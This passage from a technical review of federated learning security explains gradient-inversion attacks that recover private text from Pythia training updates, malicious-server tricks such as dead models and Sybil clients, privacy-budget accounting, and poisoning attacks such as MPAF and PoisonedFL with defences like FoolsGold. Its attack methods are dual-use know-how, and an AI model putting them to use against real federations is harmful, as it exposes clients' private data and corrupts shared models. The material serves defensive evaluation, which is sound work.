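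1. The attacker lists the tokens that occur in the mixture. Many models keep one table of embeddings for reading tokens and a separate one for predicting them, and in the reading table only the tokens that occurred have a non-zero gradient.
2. It builds candidate sentences from those tokens, one token at a time. It prefers continuations that the model finds fluent and that fit the gradient of the prediction table, which records what kind of text preceded each token.
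3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether that gradient is present in the mixture at the same strength for several of the sentence's tokens, including one near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences that pass, then returns to the first step with a cleaner mixture. It stops when a pass finds nothing new.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack on fully connected layers subtracts recovered examples in the same way. Here the subtraction roughly doubled the number of sentences recovered. In the main experiment, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The mixture could hold 2,048 tokens, while the model's hidden dimension was 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, or 78.1%, with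 no false recoveries. Across all the experiments, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences from mixtures with up to four times as many tokens as hidden dimensions.

The researchers tested the attack on public film reviews and on the archive of emails from the energy company Enron. The text recovered from the emails included names, phone numbers, a home address and a mention of a doctor's appointment. The attack needs little computing power. With 16 sentences from each of four clients, it took between 11 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

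The attack weakens as the mixture grows. From 512 film-review sentences of up to eight tokens, it recovered a little over 40%, whether the extra sentences came from more clients or from larger batches. In the largest mixtures it recovered almost nothing. It would probably fail against a round with thousands of phones, but four law firms that fine-tune a model on a few dozen short passages each are much closer to the experiment's conditions.

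Three other limits narrow the result:

- **Architecture.** The full attack works on parallel-residual models, such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which the two main parts of each block process the same input side by side. Most language models run them one after the other. A reduced version of the attack on GPT-2, which has that more common design, accepted 57 sentences over twelve settings, and only 38 of them were exact.
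- **The form of the update.** The method treats the update as an average of raw gradients, all computed at the parameters that the server sent out. Shrikanth and colleagues report the same recovery across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, but their derivation doesn't cover clients whose models move a long way during local training. When the server used FedAdam, which rescales each parameter's change separately, the attack recovered nothing. They caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.
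- **Length.** On Enron emails cut to at most 48 tokens, the attack recovered every sentence. At 96 tokens recovery fell sharply, and a third of the sentences that the attack accepted were wrong.

The researchers also tried two defences on the main experiment. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, had no effect, and the attack still recovered 100 sentences. This is expected because a shortened gradient keeps its direction and the attack estimates each sentence's strength anyway. Adding random noise cut recovery from 78.1% to zero at every level tested.

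That zero may overstate the protection from noise. The attack accepts a sentence only when the gradients match to within about half a percent, so even slight noise can make it reject the correct sentence. DAGER had the same weakness, and TIGER later recovered most of the text at noise levels where DAGER had recovered none. To know how much noise is enough against attacks not yet published, an operator needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack.

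### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives that guarantee by comparing two versions of the same training process, one with a particular record in the data and one without it. If the results are almost equally likely in both versions, nobody can learn much about the record from the result. Formally, a randomised process $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

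$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a patient's record was or was not in the training data. If $\delta$ is zero, seeing the finished model can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$, 95% for $\varepsilon = 3$ and 99.995% for $\varepsilon = 10$. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less, but the formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 10$ is very weak.

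The privacy guarantee depends as much on what counts as one record as on $\varepsilon$. If the guarantee covers single images and a patient has 30 of them, $\varepsilon$ for that patient can be up to 30 times larger. The operator of a keyboard app would normally want the guarantee to cover everything one user typed.

Training achieves the guarantee by combining clipping with noise. Clipping the earlier updates of 3, 5 and 10 at 6 turns them into 3, 5 and 6. Adding or removing one client can then change the sum by at most 6, and random noise with a standard deviation of, say, 6 makes it hard to tell whether that client took part. Clipping only limits a client's effect on the sum and doesn't hide it, which is why clipping alone did nothing against Shrikanth and colleagues' attack.

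Each round releases a new result and uses up more of the privacy budget. The simplest accounting method adds the $\varepsilon$ values from all rounds, while tighter methods give a total that grows more slowly. Hospitals that train on the same patients in every round therefore use up the budget quickly.

### Who adds the noise

With central noise, the server collects clean updates and adds noise once, to their sum. This protects against curious clients and users of the finished model, but not against the server. With local noise, each client adds noise to its update before uploading it, so a curious server receives only noisy updates.

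Local noise distorts the average much more than central noise does. Suppose 10,000 clients each clip their updates at 6. If the server adds noise of standard deviation 6 to the sum, the noise in the average has standard deviation 6 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0006. If every client adds noise of that size instead, the separate errors partly cancel, but the result is still 6 ÷ √10,000, or 0.06, which is a hundred times larger. With only three clients, the figures are 2 for central noise and about 3.5 for local noise. Central noise therefore has less of an advantage in small federations, and either kind may obscure what they are trying to learn.

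Distributed noise is meant to match the accuracy of central noise without trusting the server. Each client adds a share of noise too small to protect its own update, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum, which contains enough noise. But a dishonest client knows its share and can subtract it. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that the direct remedy is to make the honest clients' shares sufficient by themselves. If only 4 of 16 clients are honest, the total noise then has four times the necessary variance. With a single honest client, the model in the paper's digit-recognition test was unusable at every finite $\varepsilon$. The paper's own method, in which the clients generate the noise jointly so that nobody knows a share of it, matched the accuracy of central noise.

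Some of the best training methods use noise that is correlated from round to round, so that part of it cancels over time. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), such noise is hard to distribute efficiently with standard secure aggregation protocols, which makes strong formal guarantees difficult to reach in large production systems.

A server can also protect updates with a trusted execution environment, an area of its processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The environment can produce a signed statement of which program it is running, and clients check this statement before they upload. The program then adds central noise inside the environment. Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026), in *Private Computation Space*, chose this design for farms in New York and weather stations in California because protocols with several exchanges per round work poorly over rural connections.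 The design added less than 2% to the total training time. Clients have to trust the chip instead of the server's operator, though, and the researchers' threat model excludes attacks on the hardware.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

Lei and colleagues tested both central and local noise on two tasks. The first was outlining plants in photographs from three sites, scored by overlap with the correct outline. The second was predicting the next day's water loss from soil and plants at ten stations, scored by the share of variation explained. A perfect score is 1 on both tasks. The table also includes local noise results from *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), whose noise-free baseline is a model trained on pooled data.

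| Task | Noise | ε | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant outlines, 3 sites | Central | 10 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Plant outlines, 3 sites | Local | 100 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Water loss, 10 stations | Central | 10.49 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Water loss, 10 stations | Local | about 63 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Medical classification | Local | 100 | 78.6% | 55.2% |
| Medical classification | Local | 500 | 78.6% | 70.2% |
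| Medical classification | Local | 2,000 | 78.6% | 75.6% |

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that a central privacy budget covers the sequence of models that the server releases, while a local one covers the messages that each client sends. The same algorithm with the same noise can therefore have very different central and local budgets, so a local $\varepsilon$ of 100 can't be compared directly with a central $\varepsilon$ of 10. Even so, a local budget in the hundreds gives almost no formal protection, and the medical model needed a budget of 2,000 to come within three points of its baseline.

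A prospective member should also compare the noisy model with what it could train alone. On the plant task, the best site reached 0.72 alone and the worst reached 0.58. With central noise, the federation's model reached 0.71, a large gain for the worst site but not for the best. With local noise, all three sites would have done better training alone. Similarly, the California station with the best data reached 0.86 alone and 0.84 in the federation with central noise.

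The number of clients per round made a large difference, as expected from the arithmetic. With central noise, the water-loss model collapsed when the server averaged three updates or fewer at a time, but reached 0.85 to 0.87 with eight or more. However, waiting for more updates can slow training. When stations were often offline, a server that waited for all ten could not finish the planned training within a week.

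Reported privacy budgets ($\varepsilon$) need checking, because a paper's abstract and method section can disagree. Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, simulated eight hospitals that add noise during local training. Accuracy at separating normal from abnormal scans fell from 98.52% to a little above 82%, and the best result on the harder diagnostic tasks was 68.42%. The abstract gives $\varepsilon$ as below 1.0, which would be strong privacy. In the method section, however, each client takes 12,500 noisy steps at 2.42 each, which adds up to 30,250, or about 270 by the paper's estimate under tighter accounting. With either of those totals, the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, and the hospitals would have lost 16 points of screening accuracy to get it.

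Very small privacy budgets make models perform much worse on many tasks. In *GraMFedDHAR* (2025), a federated model that recognises people's physical activities scored above 95% without noise and 90% at an $\varepsilon$ of 2.5, but struggled to exceed 50% at 0.1. Results from private training on pooled data may also be poor predictors of federated performance. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026), the same private method with the same noise setting classified 76.11% of test images correctly when one machine held all the data and 45.40% in a federation. A modified method raised the federated result by about 11 percentage points and the pooled result by about one, so the choice of training method can matter as much as the privacy budget.

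The most encouraging figures come from Google's Gboard, where each round can draw on thousands of phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a live test of an English model trained with a trusted execution environment instead of a trusted server. The new model used a third of the production model's privacy budget, 0.215 against 0.641 measured in zCDP. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, these correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of at most about 3.4 and 6.1 under a standard conversion. Users typed as fast as before and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about as often, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

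## Checking what a dishonest server could still learn

Secure aggregation and distributed noise both rely on the server to invite real clients and send them all the model that training produced, but neither verifies that it does. A malicious server can therefore make the sum reveal one client's data without breaking the cryptography.

In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) consider a server that misbehaves in only a few rounds and trains normally in the others. The finished model still works well, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect the server. Two or three employees can often approve a change to the company's code, so this could happen without management knowing.

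### Parameters that separate individual records

An honest-but-curious server can recover a record by simple division only if that record happens to be the only one that activates some neuron in the first layer. A malicious server can choose parameters that make this happen.

*No More Guessing* (April 2026) presents an attack of this kind, aimed mainly at tables of numbers. In the earlier example, the two patients have inputs (2, 5) and (4, 1) and error signals of 0.1 and 0.3. The server gives neurons A and B the same weights, (1, 1), so both neurons compute totals of 7 and 5 for the two patients. It sets A's bias to −6 and B's to −4, so A responds only to totals above 6 and B only to totals above 4.

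| | Patients who activate it | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | First | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | Both | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| B minus A | Second | (1.2, 0.3) | 0.3 |

Dividing the last row's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives (4, 1), the second patient's record. With 1,000 neurons, the server can cut the range of totals into 999 slices and do the same subtraction for each. The subtraction works only if a record's error signal reaches both neurons in a known proportion. The server ensures this by choosing later layers whose ReLUs respond the same way to every record.

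A slice may contain several records, and division then returns a mixture. People can often recognise a mixture of two photographs, but a mixture of two patients may look like a third patient. The attack therefore tests whether each result is a single record or a mixture. In the next round, the server adds boundaries inside each occupied slice and redraws the last layer's weights at random, which changes the error signals. If a slice contains only the first patient, its gradient might change from 0.1 × (2, 5) to 0.2 × (2, 5), which has the same direction. If it contains both patients, the gradient might change from (1.4, 0.8) to 0.2 × (2, 5) + 0.1 × (4, 1) = (0.8, 1.1), which has a different direction. In general, the server checks whether the old gradient is a combination of the gradients from the new, narrower slices. If the records are linearly independent, a mixture has practically no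 chance of passing.

In the main experiment, a client held 2,048 Californian census records and trained a network to predict income. Each round, the client sent one gradient computed on all its records. The attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and certified them all in the twelfth. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with advance knowledge of how closely the records were spaced. After four rounds it had found nearly 1,000 true records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

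Longer local training weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attack recovered between 25% and 84% of 1,024 records in 30 rounds, depending on the batch size and the number of passes over the data. The certificates also became less reliable, with false records making up to a fifth of the output.

The attack works only on a client that returns with the same records round after round, which a hospital may well do but a phone that takes part once will not. The researchers didn't test secure aggregation or noise, so the results apply to a server that can see a single client's update.

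In *FedCVESA* (2026), the server also controls the clients' training program. It adds a term to the training objective of chosen clients that gradually writes selected private records into the model's parameters, then reads the records out of the global model. A client that inspects only the parameters it receives can miss the attack, because the added term is in the training objective.

### Different models for different clients

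*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how a server can extract one client's update from a secure sum without controlling any client. The server sends the real model to the victim and a "dead" model to everyone else. The dead model contains ReLU neurons with zero weights and a bias of zero or less, which output zero for every input and therefore have zero gradient.

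Suppose three clients would normally send 3, 5 and 10, and the third is the victim. The server sends dead models to the first two, so they compute updates of 0. The secure sum is then 10, the victim's update. The attack works equally well with a million clients. Secure aggregation computes the sum correctly, but its security proof assumes the server can't influence honest clients' inputs.

Clients with dead models could easily detect that every gradient is zero, which almost never happens in honest training. If they then sent nothing, too few clients would remain and the round would fail, which would protect the victim. The victim can't detect the attack alone because it has received an ordinary model.

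A less conspicuous version of the attack lets the server learn the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular photograph is in the victim's batch. The server alters the other clients' models so that just two parameters have zero gradient. It trains the victim's model so that those parameters have a non-zero gradient only if the photograph is present. After secure aggregation, the sum for the two parameters comes from the victim alone.

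Pasquini and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with three image collections and 50 target photographs per setting. The attack always detected a photograph that was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst setting. Most errors were false alarms caused by similar pictures. Two zeros among the parameters' gradients are hard to notice, because normal gradients also contain many zeros, especially late in training.

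Distributed noise offers some protection here because the other clients are genuine and still add their shares of it. If the server replaces those clients with Sybils, it can remove their noise too.

### Ninety-nine Sybils and one real client

Suppose a round has 100 clients, 99 of them Sybils run by the server, and the real client's update is 5. If every Sybil sends 0, the secure sum is 5. If each Sybil instead sends a plausible value, such as 2, the sum is 203, and the server subtracts 198 to recover the 5. This works because the sum contains no other real client's update.

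The victim's noise offers much less protection than it should. Clients in this federation clip their updates at 6, and together they are supposed to add noise with a standard deviation of 6. Under the rule that Boenisch and colleagues use, each of $M$ clients adds noise with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{M-1}} = \frac{6}{\sqrt{99}} \approx 0.60.$$

In an honest round, 100 such shares combine to a standard deviation of about 6.03. The Sybils add no noise, or add noise that the server knows and subtracts, so the server sees 5 with a standard deviation of only 0.60, the victim's own share. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a standard conversion puts the privacy loss from this round at an $\varepsilon$ of about 97, compared with 5.3 in an honest round. Larger rounds make this worse, since the victim's share of the noise falls to 0.19 with 999 Sybils.

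Boenisch and colleagues simulated rounds of 50 clients, each with 20 small photographs, to find out how many Sybils the attack needs. The server also altered the model's first layer so that many neurons each responded to only one image. The table shows how many of the victim's images the server could separate from the rest.

| Real clients, including the victim | Sybils | Victim's images separated |
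|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 45 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 30 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 20 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 0% |

A separated image can still be very noisy. The server can reduce the noise by averaging copies recovered from different neurons, since the altered layer exposed some images up to 70 times. In the published examples, this made several photographs recognisable. However, the planned total noise in those examples was only a tenth of the clipping limit, which would have given very weak privacy even in an honest round. The examples are therefore poor evidence about federations with strong noise, although the arithmetic of the missing shares applies to those too.

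A company with money to spend can run Sybils inside a real federation. Google researchers once added 189 of their own devices to Gboard's training for an experiment, alongside real users' phones. To exclude Sybils, secure aggregation protocols assume a trustworthy registry of clients' public keys. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, objects that a key lets a client send a message securely to its intended recipient but doesn't show that the recipient is trustworthy. The registry therefore helps only if someone independent of the server decides who gets a key.

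### Whether clients can recognise a manipulated model

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that these attacks are not a serious threat in practice, because an attack can't both extract data effectively and stay hidden. Some early attacks insert an extra layer at the start of the network, but standard software rejects or ignores parameters for a layer the client's model doesn't have. Others set weights by hand and leave visible patterns. The subtlest attacks use trained parameters that look natural, but the leading example depends on batch normalisation, which many newer models avoid. Several steps of local training also tend to overwrite the server's changes.

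They also propose a check that runs before normal training. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples and tracks the mean, spread and largest value in the layers that attackers usually target. It then measures how many standard deviations each figure has moved from its recent average. In an honest model these scores stayed below 4,000, while one manipulated model produced a score of 97.5 billion. The check took less than a second, though on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The published detection results cover only one attack on one image classifier, so they give little support to a claim about all known attacks.

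The April 2026 attack avoids most of these objections. It adds no layer, because networks for tabular data often already start with a fully connected one. It doesn't use batch normalisation, and it recovered at least a quarter of the records despite several local training steps. But it also assumes that clients never inspect the model. A client that did would find 1,000 identical rows of weights in the first layer, which honest training would practically never produce.

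Wang and Li's statistics might still miss the pattern, because a layer of identical rows can have an ordinary mean and spread. Comparing the rows directly would reveal it. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) look for such improbable weight structures and for odd behaviour of the error and gradients during training. They report that clients can detect four newer attacks this way, including one that relies on identical rows. The client has to keep a copy of its own model from the last round it joined.

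A client using this check should look for rows that are multiples of each other as well as exact copies. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive number doesn't move its boundary, so an attacker could disguise the copies this way without weakening the attack.

Wang and Li are probably right about the 2026 attack in its published form, provided that clients run the right check. Their broader conclusion goes too far, because a server with 99 Sybils can isolate the victim's update without altering the model. It can then apply an attack that works on unaltered models, such as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's subtraction attack. Clients therefore need to know who else is in the round, even if they check the model perfectly.

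### What a client can demand

Each of the following demands removes one of the server's powers and leaves others in place.

| Demand | What it prevents | What the client must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that all clients received the same model | Dead models sent to everyone but the victim | The registry of client keys, and that the shared model is honest |
| Selection of participants outside the server's control | Surrounding a chosen victim with Sybils | The draw, and that most of the pool is real |
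| Attested hardware | Secret changes to the server's program | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the program |
| Published server code | Flaws that reviewers can find in the code | That the server runs the published version |
| Full local noise | Exact recovery, whatever the server and other clients do | The client's own software |

Pasquini and colleagues suggest two ways to prove that everyone has the same model. In the first, each client signs a short fingerprint of the model it received, and the server passes the signatures on to the other clients. This can take an extra exchange of messages. In the second, each pair of clients derives its mask from the model as well as from their shared secret. The masks cancel if both clients received the same model, but if the models differ, one client might add 7 while the other subtracts 31, making the total wrong by 24. Real masks are large enough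 that the server would get only a meaningless number.

Neither method helps if the server sends the same harmful model to everyone, or if the other 99 clients are Sybils that will sign anything. The methods also don't suit federations that let clients train on different versions of the model at the same time. A few hospitals could compare fingerprints by telephone, which removes the server from the exchange.

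Clients can make selection independent of the server by deciding at random whether to join a round. If 1% of a million registered phones are Sybils, a random draw of 50 phones will contain one Sybil or none about nine times in ten. The experiment above suggests that this would protect the victim, since the server separated none of the victim's images when 40 of the 50 clients were real. But random selection is useless if most of the registered phones are Sybils. The server also relays the messages, so it could discard those from real clients and claim that those clients had dropped out. The client therefore needs a minimum number of participants that the server can't lower, and some assurance that Sybils don't count toward that minimum.

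Full local noise is the only demand on the list that protects a client when everyone else is dishonest. In the example, the victim itself would add noise with a standard deviation of 6, which the Sybils could not reduce. This noise lowers accuracy, as described earlier. Gilbert proposes adding more local noise as the number of clients grows, because averaging dilutes it. If 100 clients each add noise of 6, the noise in the average is 0.6. With 10,000 clients, each could add 60 and the average would be just as noisy. This helps large federations much more than small ones, and a phone's owner usually can't change how much noise the app adds.

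Publishing the server's code lets outsiders look for mistakes and hidden functions, but it doesn't show which program the server is running. Attested hardware, such as the trusted execution environments described earlier, can show which program is running, but not whether that program is harmful. Published code and attestation therefore work best together. Boenisch and colleagues also recommend publishing the client's code, since the client program handles the raw data and adds any local noise.

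### Attested hardware in Gboard

Google combines attestation and published code in its new training system for Gboard, which *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes. The servers' trusted execution environments rely on two processor features, AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. An upload goes through five steps:

1. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that itself runs on attested hardware. It also receives an access policy, which names the exact programs that may process the data.
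2. It checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and the policy.
3. It encrypts its training data and uploads it, with the policy cryptographically attached.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to attested machines running a program that the policy names.
5. That program trains the model, adds the noise and releases the result.

*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) states the principle behind this design that the server can decrypt an upload only under a policy the device has approved. Under the old system, skilled users could inspect the software on their phones but could not verify what the server did.

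Phones used to upload gradients, but in the new system they upload encrypted training data. Because that data no longer stays on the phone, the server's hardware has to keep it from Google's staff. In return, the training program can add all the noise itself, so if 99 of 100 uploads came from Sybils, the hundredth person's data would still get the full noise of 6.

The operator might try to average out the noise by running the same round repeatedly. To prevent this, the key service records the training's progress. If a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206, it may restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It may not restart from an earlier state, because it would then release round 200's model again with fresh noise.

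Users still have to trust Google's software on the phone to carry out these checks, and trust outsiders to read the public log. They also have to trust the processors, though Google's researchers acknowledge that the current generation has known security limitations. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), the paper that set out the system's design, cites an attack called WeSee that breaks SEV-SNP by sending it malicious interrupts. Interrupts are signals that make a processor pause one task to handle another. The operator controls the machines, so it is in the best position to attempt such an attack.

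## Deciding who may join: defending against Sybil identities

The operator of an honest server also has reason to doubt the participants, because a hundred accounts may all belong to one person. The operator can look for signs of collusion in the updates or control who gets an account.

### Why someone has to vouch for identities

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that the members of a large network can't reliably tell each other apart unless an authority identifies them. Without an authority, a member sees only messages, so the most it can do is set each newcomer a task that one party could not perform twice at once, such as replying within a short time, storing a large amount of unique data or solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing.

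Such tests still let an attacker create identities in proportion to its resources. A puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest phone, so someone whose computer is 1,000 times faster can pass as 1,000 phones. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or the attacker can reuse one computer to pass as any number of newcomers, one after another. Existing members could vouch for newcomers instead, but if it takes only three members to admit someone, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

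Some systems implicitly depend on an authority to limit Sybil identities. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses and therefore depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A change to the address system, proposed for unrelated privacy reasons, would have removed much of that protection.

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which have no centre. The operator of a federation can act as the authority or rely on another one, but a list of accounts is not enough, because one party could hold several. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybils completely, and that it works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity. Douceur offers no method for ensuring this.

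### How averaging turns identities into influence

If $n$ honest clients and $m$ Sybils all declare the same number of examples, the Sybils control a share of the average equal to

$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

An attacker who adds two Sybils to ten honest hospitals controls a sixth of the clients. Adding ten gives the attacker half, and adding ninety gives nine tenths. Selecting clients at random doesn't change the attacker's share on average, since Sybils that make up a sixth of the registered phones will also make up about a sixth of those selected in a typical round.

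An attacker may need a much smaller share, because only some of the honest clients hold data relevant to the attack. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. They used ten honest clients, each with images of only one handwritten digit, and added Sybils with images of 1s labelled as 7s.

| Sybils | 1s read correctly | 1s read as 7s | Accuracy on the other digits |
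|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The two Sybils made up a sixth of the participants, but they outnumbered the one honest client that held any 1s. Accuracy on the other digits barely changed, so an operator would have had to check each digit separately to see exactly what had gone wrong. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used a one-layer model and an extreme division of the data. A similar weakness could still arise in a medical federation if only one hospital treats a rare disease.

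### Looking for clients that resemble each other

Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, assumes that Sybils with a common aim send more similar updates than honest clients do. It gives each client a weight in six steps:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. Random variation between batches can hide a common aim in one round, but it matters less in the total.
2. The server computes the cosine similarity of each pair of totals. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The parameters with the most influence on the model's output count the most.
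3. It records each client's highest similarity to any other client.
4. It "pardons" clients that happen to resemble a more suspicious one. If an honest client's highest similarity is 0.4 and the other client's is 0.98, the server multiplies the honest client's similarity to it by 0.4/0.98.
5. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 to get a weight, then divides all the weights by the largest.
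6. It pushes the weights towards the extremes with a logarithmic function. At the standard setting, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and a weight above about 0.62 becomes 1.

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 0.4 to the only honest client. Pardoning lowers the honest client's highest similarity to 0.16, so its weight is 0.84, while each Sybil's is 0.02. Dividing these weights by 0.84 gives 1 and about 0.02, and the last step turns these into 1 and 0, so the server ignores both Sybils.

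This defence becomes more reliable as the number of Sybils grows, because each then has more others like it. In one test it protected ten honest clients against 990 Sybils. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplices. In one test on network traffic, it also wrongly penalised an honest client.

Fung and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the defence works. One Sybil can add random noise to its update while another subtracts the same noise, so the updates look different but the noise cancels out in the average. This worked when all parameters counted equally in the comparison, but not when the server compared only the most influential ones, fewer than a tenth of the total. Another tactic is to send harmful updates only in rounds when the Sybils' similarity is low enough. In one setting, this required at least ten Sybils for every honest client with opposing data,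 which an attacker can easily supply if identities are easy to create.

FoolsGold requires the server to see each client's update, so it can't be used with secure aggregation. The server also has to recognise clients from round to round to add up their updates, which is easy with hospitals but not with anonymous phones that may take part only once.

### What fake clients can do and what they cost

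Much research on poisoning assumed that the attacker takes over genuine clients. This is expensive at the scale of a phone keyboard, where an attacker might control only 0.01% of the devices. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) considered an attacker who creates fake clients instead. Phone emulators, programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer, are often free, and one computer can run many. *Fake or Compromised? (2024)* describes such an attack as the simplest of its kind, requiring the least knowledge and ability.

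An emulated phone has no real user data, but it does receive the global model. In the MPAF attack, the attacker generates a model $w'$ with random parameters, which is useless by design. In every round, each fake client sends

$$g = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number. If a parameter is 5 in the global model and 1 in the useless one, a $\lambda$ of 1,000 gives an update of −4,000. When one client in 100 sends this, it moves the average by −40.

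Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients on three datasets. With plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model to random guessing. They did less damage when the server used a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter. But even though the server knew how many clients were fake, 100 of them still lowered accuracy on a shopping dataset by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%. When the server limited the size of updates, accuracy on a dataset of clothing images reached at most 0.68 under attack, compared with 0.85 without an attack.

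Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that MPAF partly cancels itself out. In their test, more than 35% of the parameters in a fake update changed direction from one round to the next. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, pushes each parameter in a randomly chosen direction, up or down, that stays the same throughout training. Even if a defence removes most of the push in each round, the remainder accumulates.

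The attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses, so PoisonedFL adjusts its strength by trial and error. It compares the global model's movement over the past 50 rounds with the directions it chose at the start. In a model with 1,000 parameters, about 500 would move in the chosen direction by chance, while 540 would be good evidence that the attack is getting past the defence. Without such evidence, the fake clients reduce the size of their updates by 30%. They also use the global model's last change to estimate where honest updates have large and small values, and copy that pattern.

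Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was fake. They tried plain averaging and eight defences on five datasets. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the finished model was close to random guessing or worse. On a set of small colour photographs, 60 fake clients were enough to defeat six of the eight defences. The researchers then built a detector that looked for clients whose updates never changed direction. It found the fakes easily, but when they reversed more than about 8% of their directions at random, it found none and the attack still worked.

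Both experiments assume that the server admits every fake client, so they don't show how much it would cost to get them admitted. If registration is open, an attacker pays for little more than the computers that run the emulators. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that client verification could detect emulated clients, and that an attacker might do better by infecting genuine phones with malware. To control 20% of a federation of a million phones, the attacker would have to infect 200,000. An identity check can therefore make an attack far more expensive, even if it can't make one impossible.

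### A comparison on hospital records

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, compared an identity check with defences that examine updates. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions from the research database MIMIC-IV unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. In one version of the split, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions each, and their death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. The hospitals trained a small network to predict which patients died in hospital, about 2% of the total, from seven facts such as age, insurance and number of diagnoses.

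The researchers measured the model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients the wrong way round.

Between 2 and 15 Sybils joined at round 10 of 50, making up 17% to 60% of the participants. Each claimed to have the average number of examples. In one attack, all the Sybils sent the same list of random numbers. In another, they trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed, so that their updates looked more like a hospital's. The table gives the average AUC after the last round.

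| Defence | No attack | 5 identical Sybils | 10 identical Sybils | 5 label-flipping Sybils | 10 label-flipping Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 0.874 | 0.568 | Collapsed | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.500 | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| FoolsGold | 0.889 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credential check, then plain averaging | 0.874 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.873 |

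The median, which takes the middle value of each parameter, worked well while the Sybils were a minority. When ten of the twenty participants were Sybils sending identical values, those values always filled at least one of the two middle places, so the Sybils could determine the result. The model then gave every patient the same score. Ten label-flipping Sybils did more harm, because they trained the model to rank patients who died as safer than those who survived.

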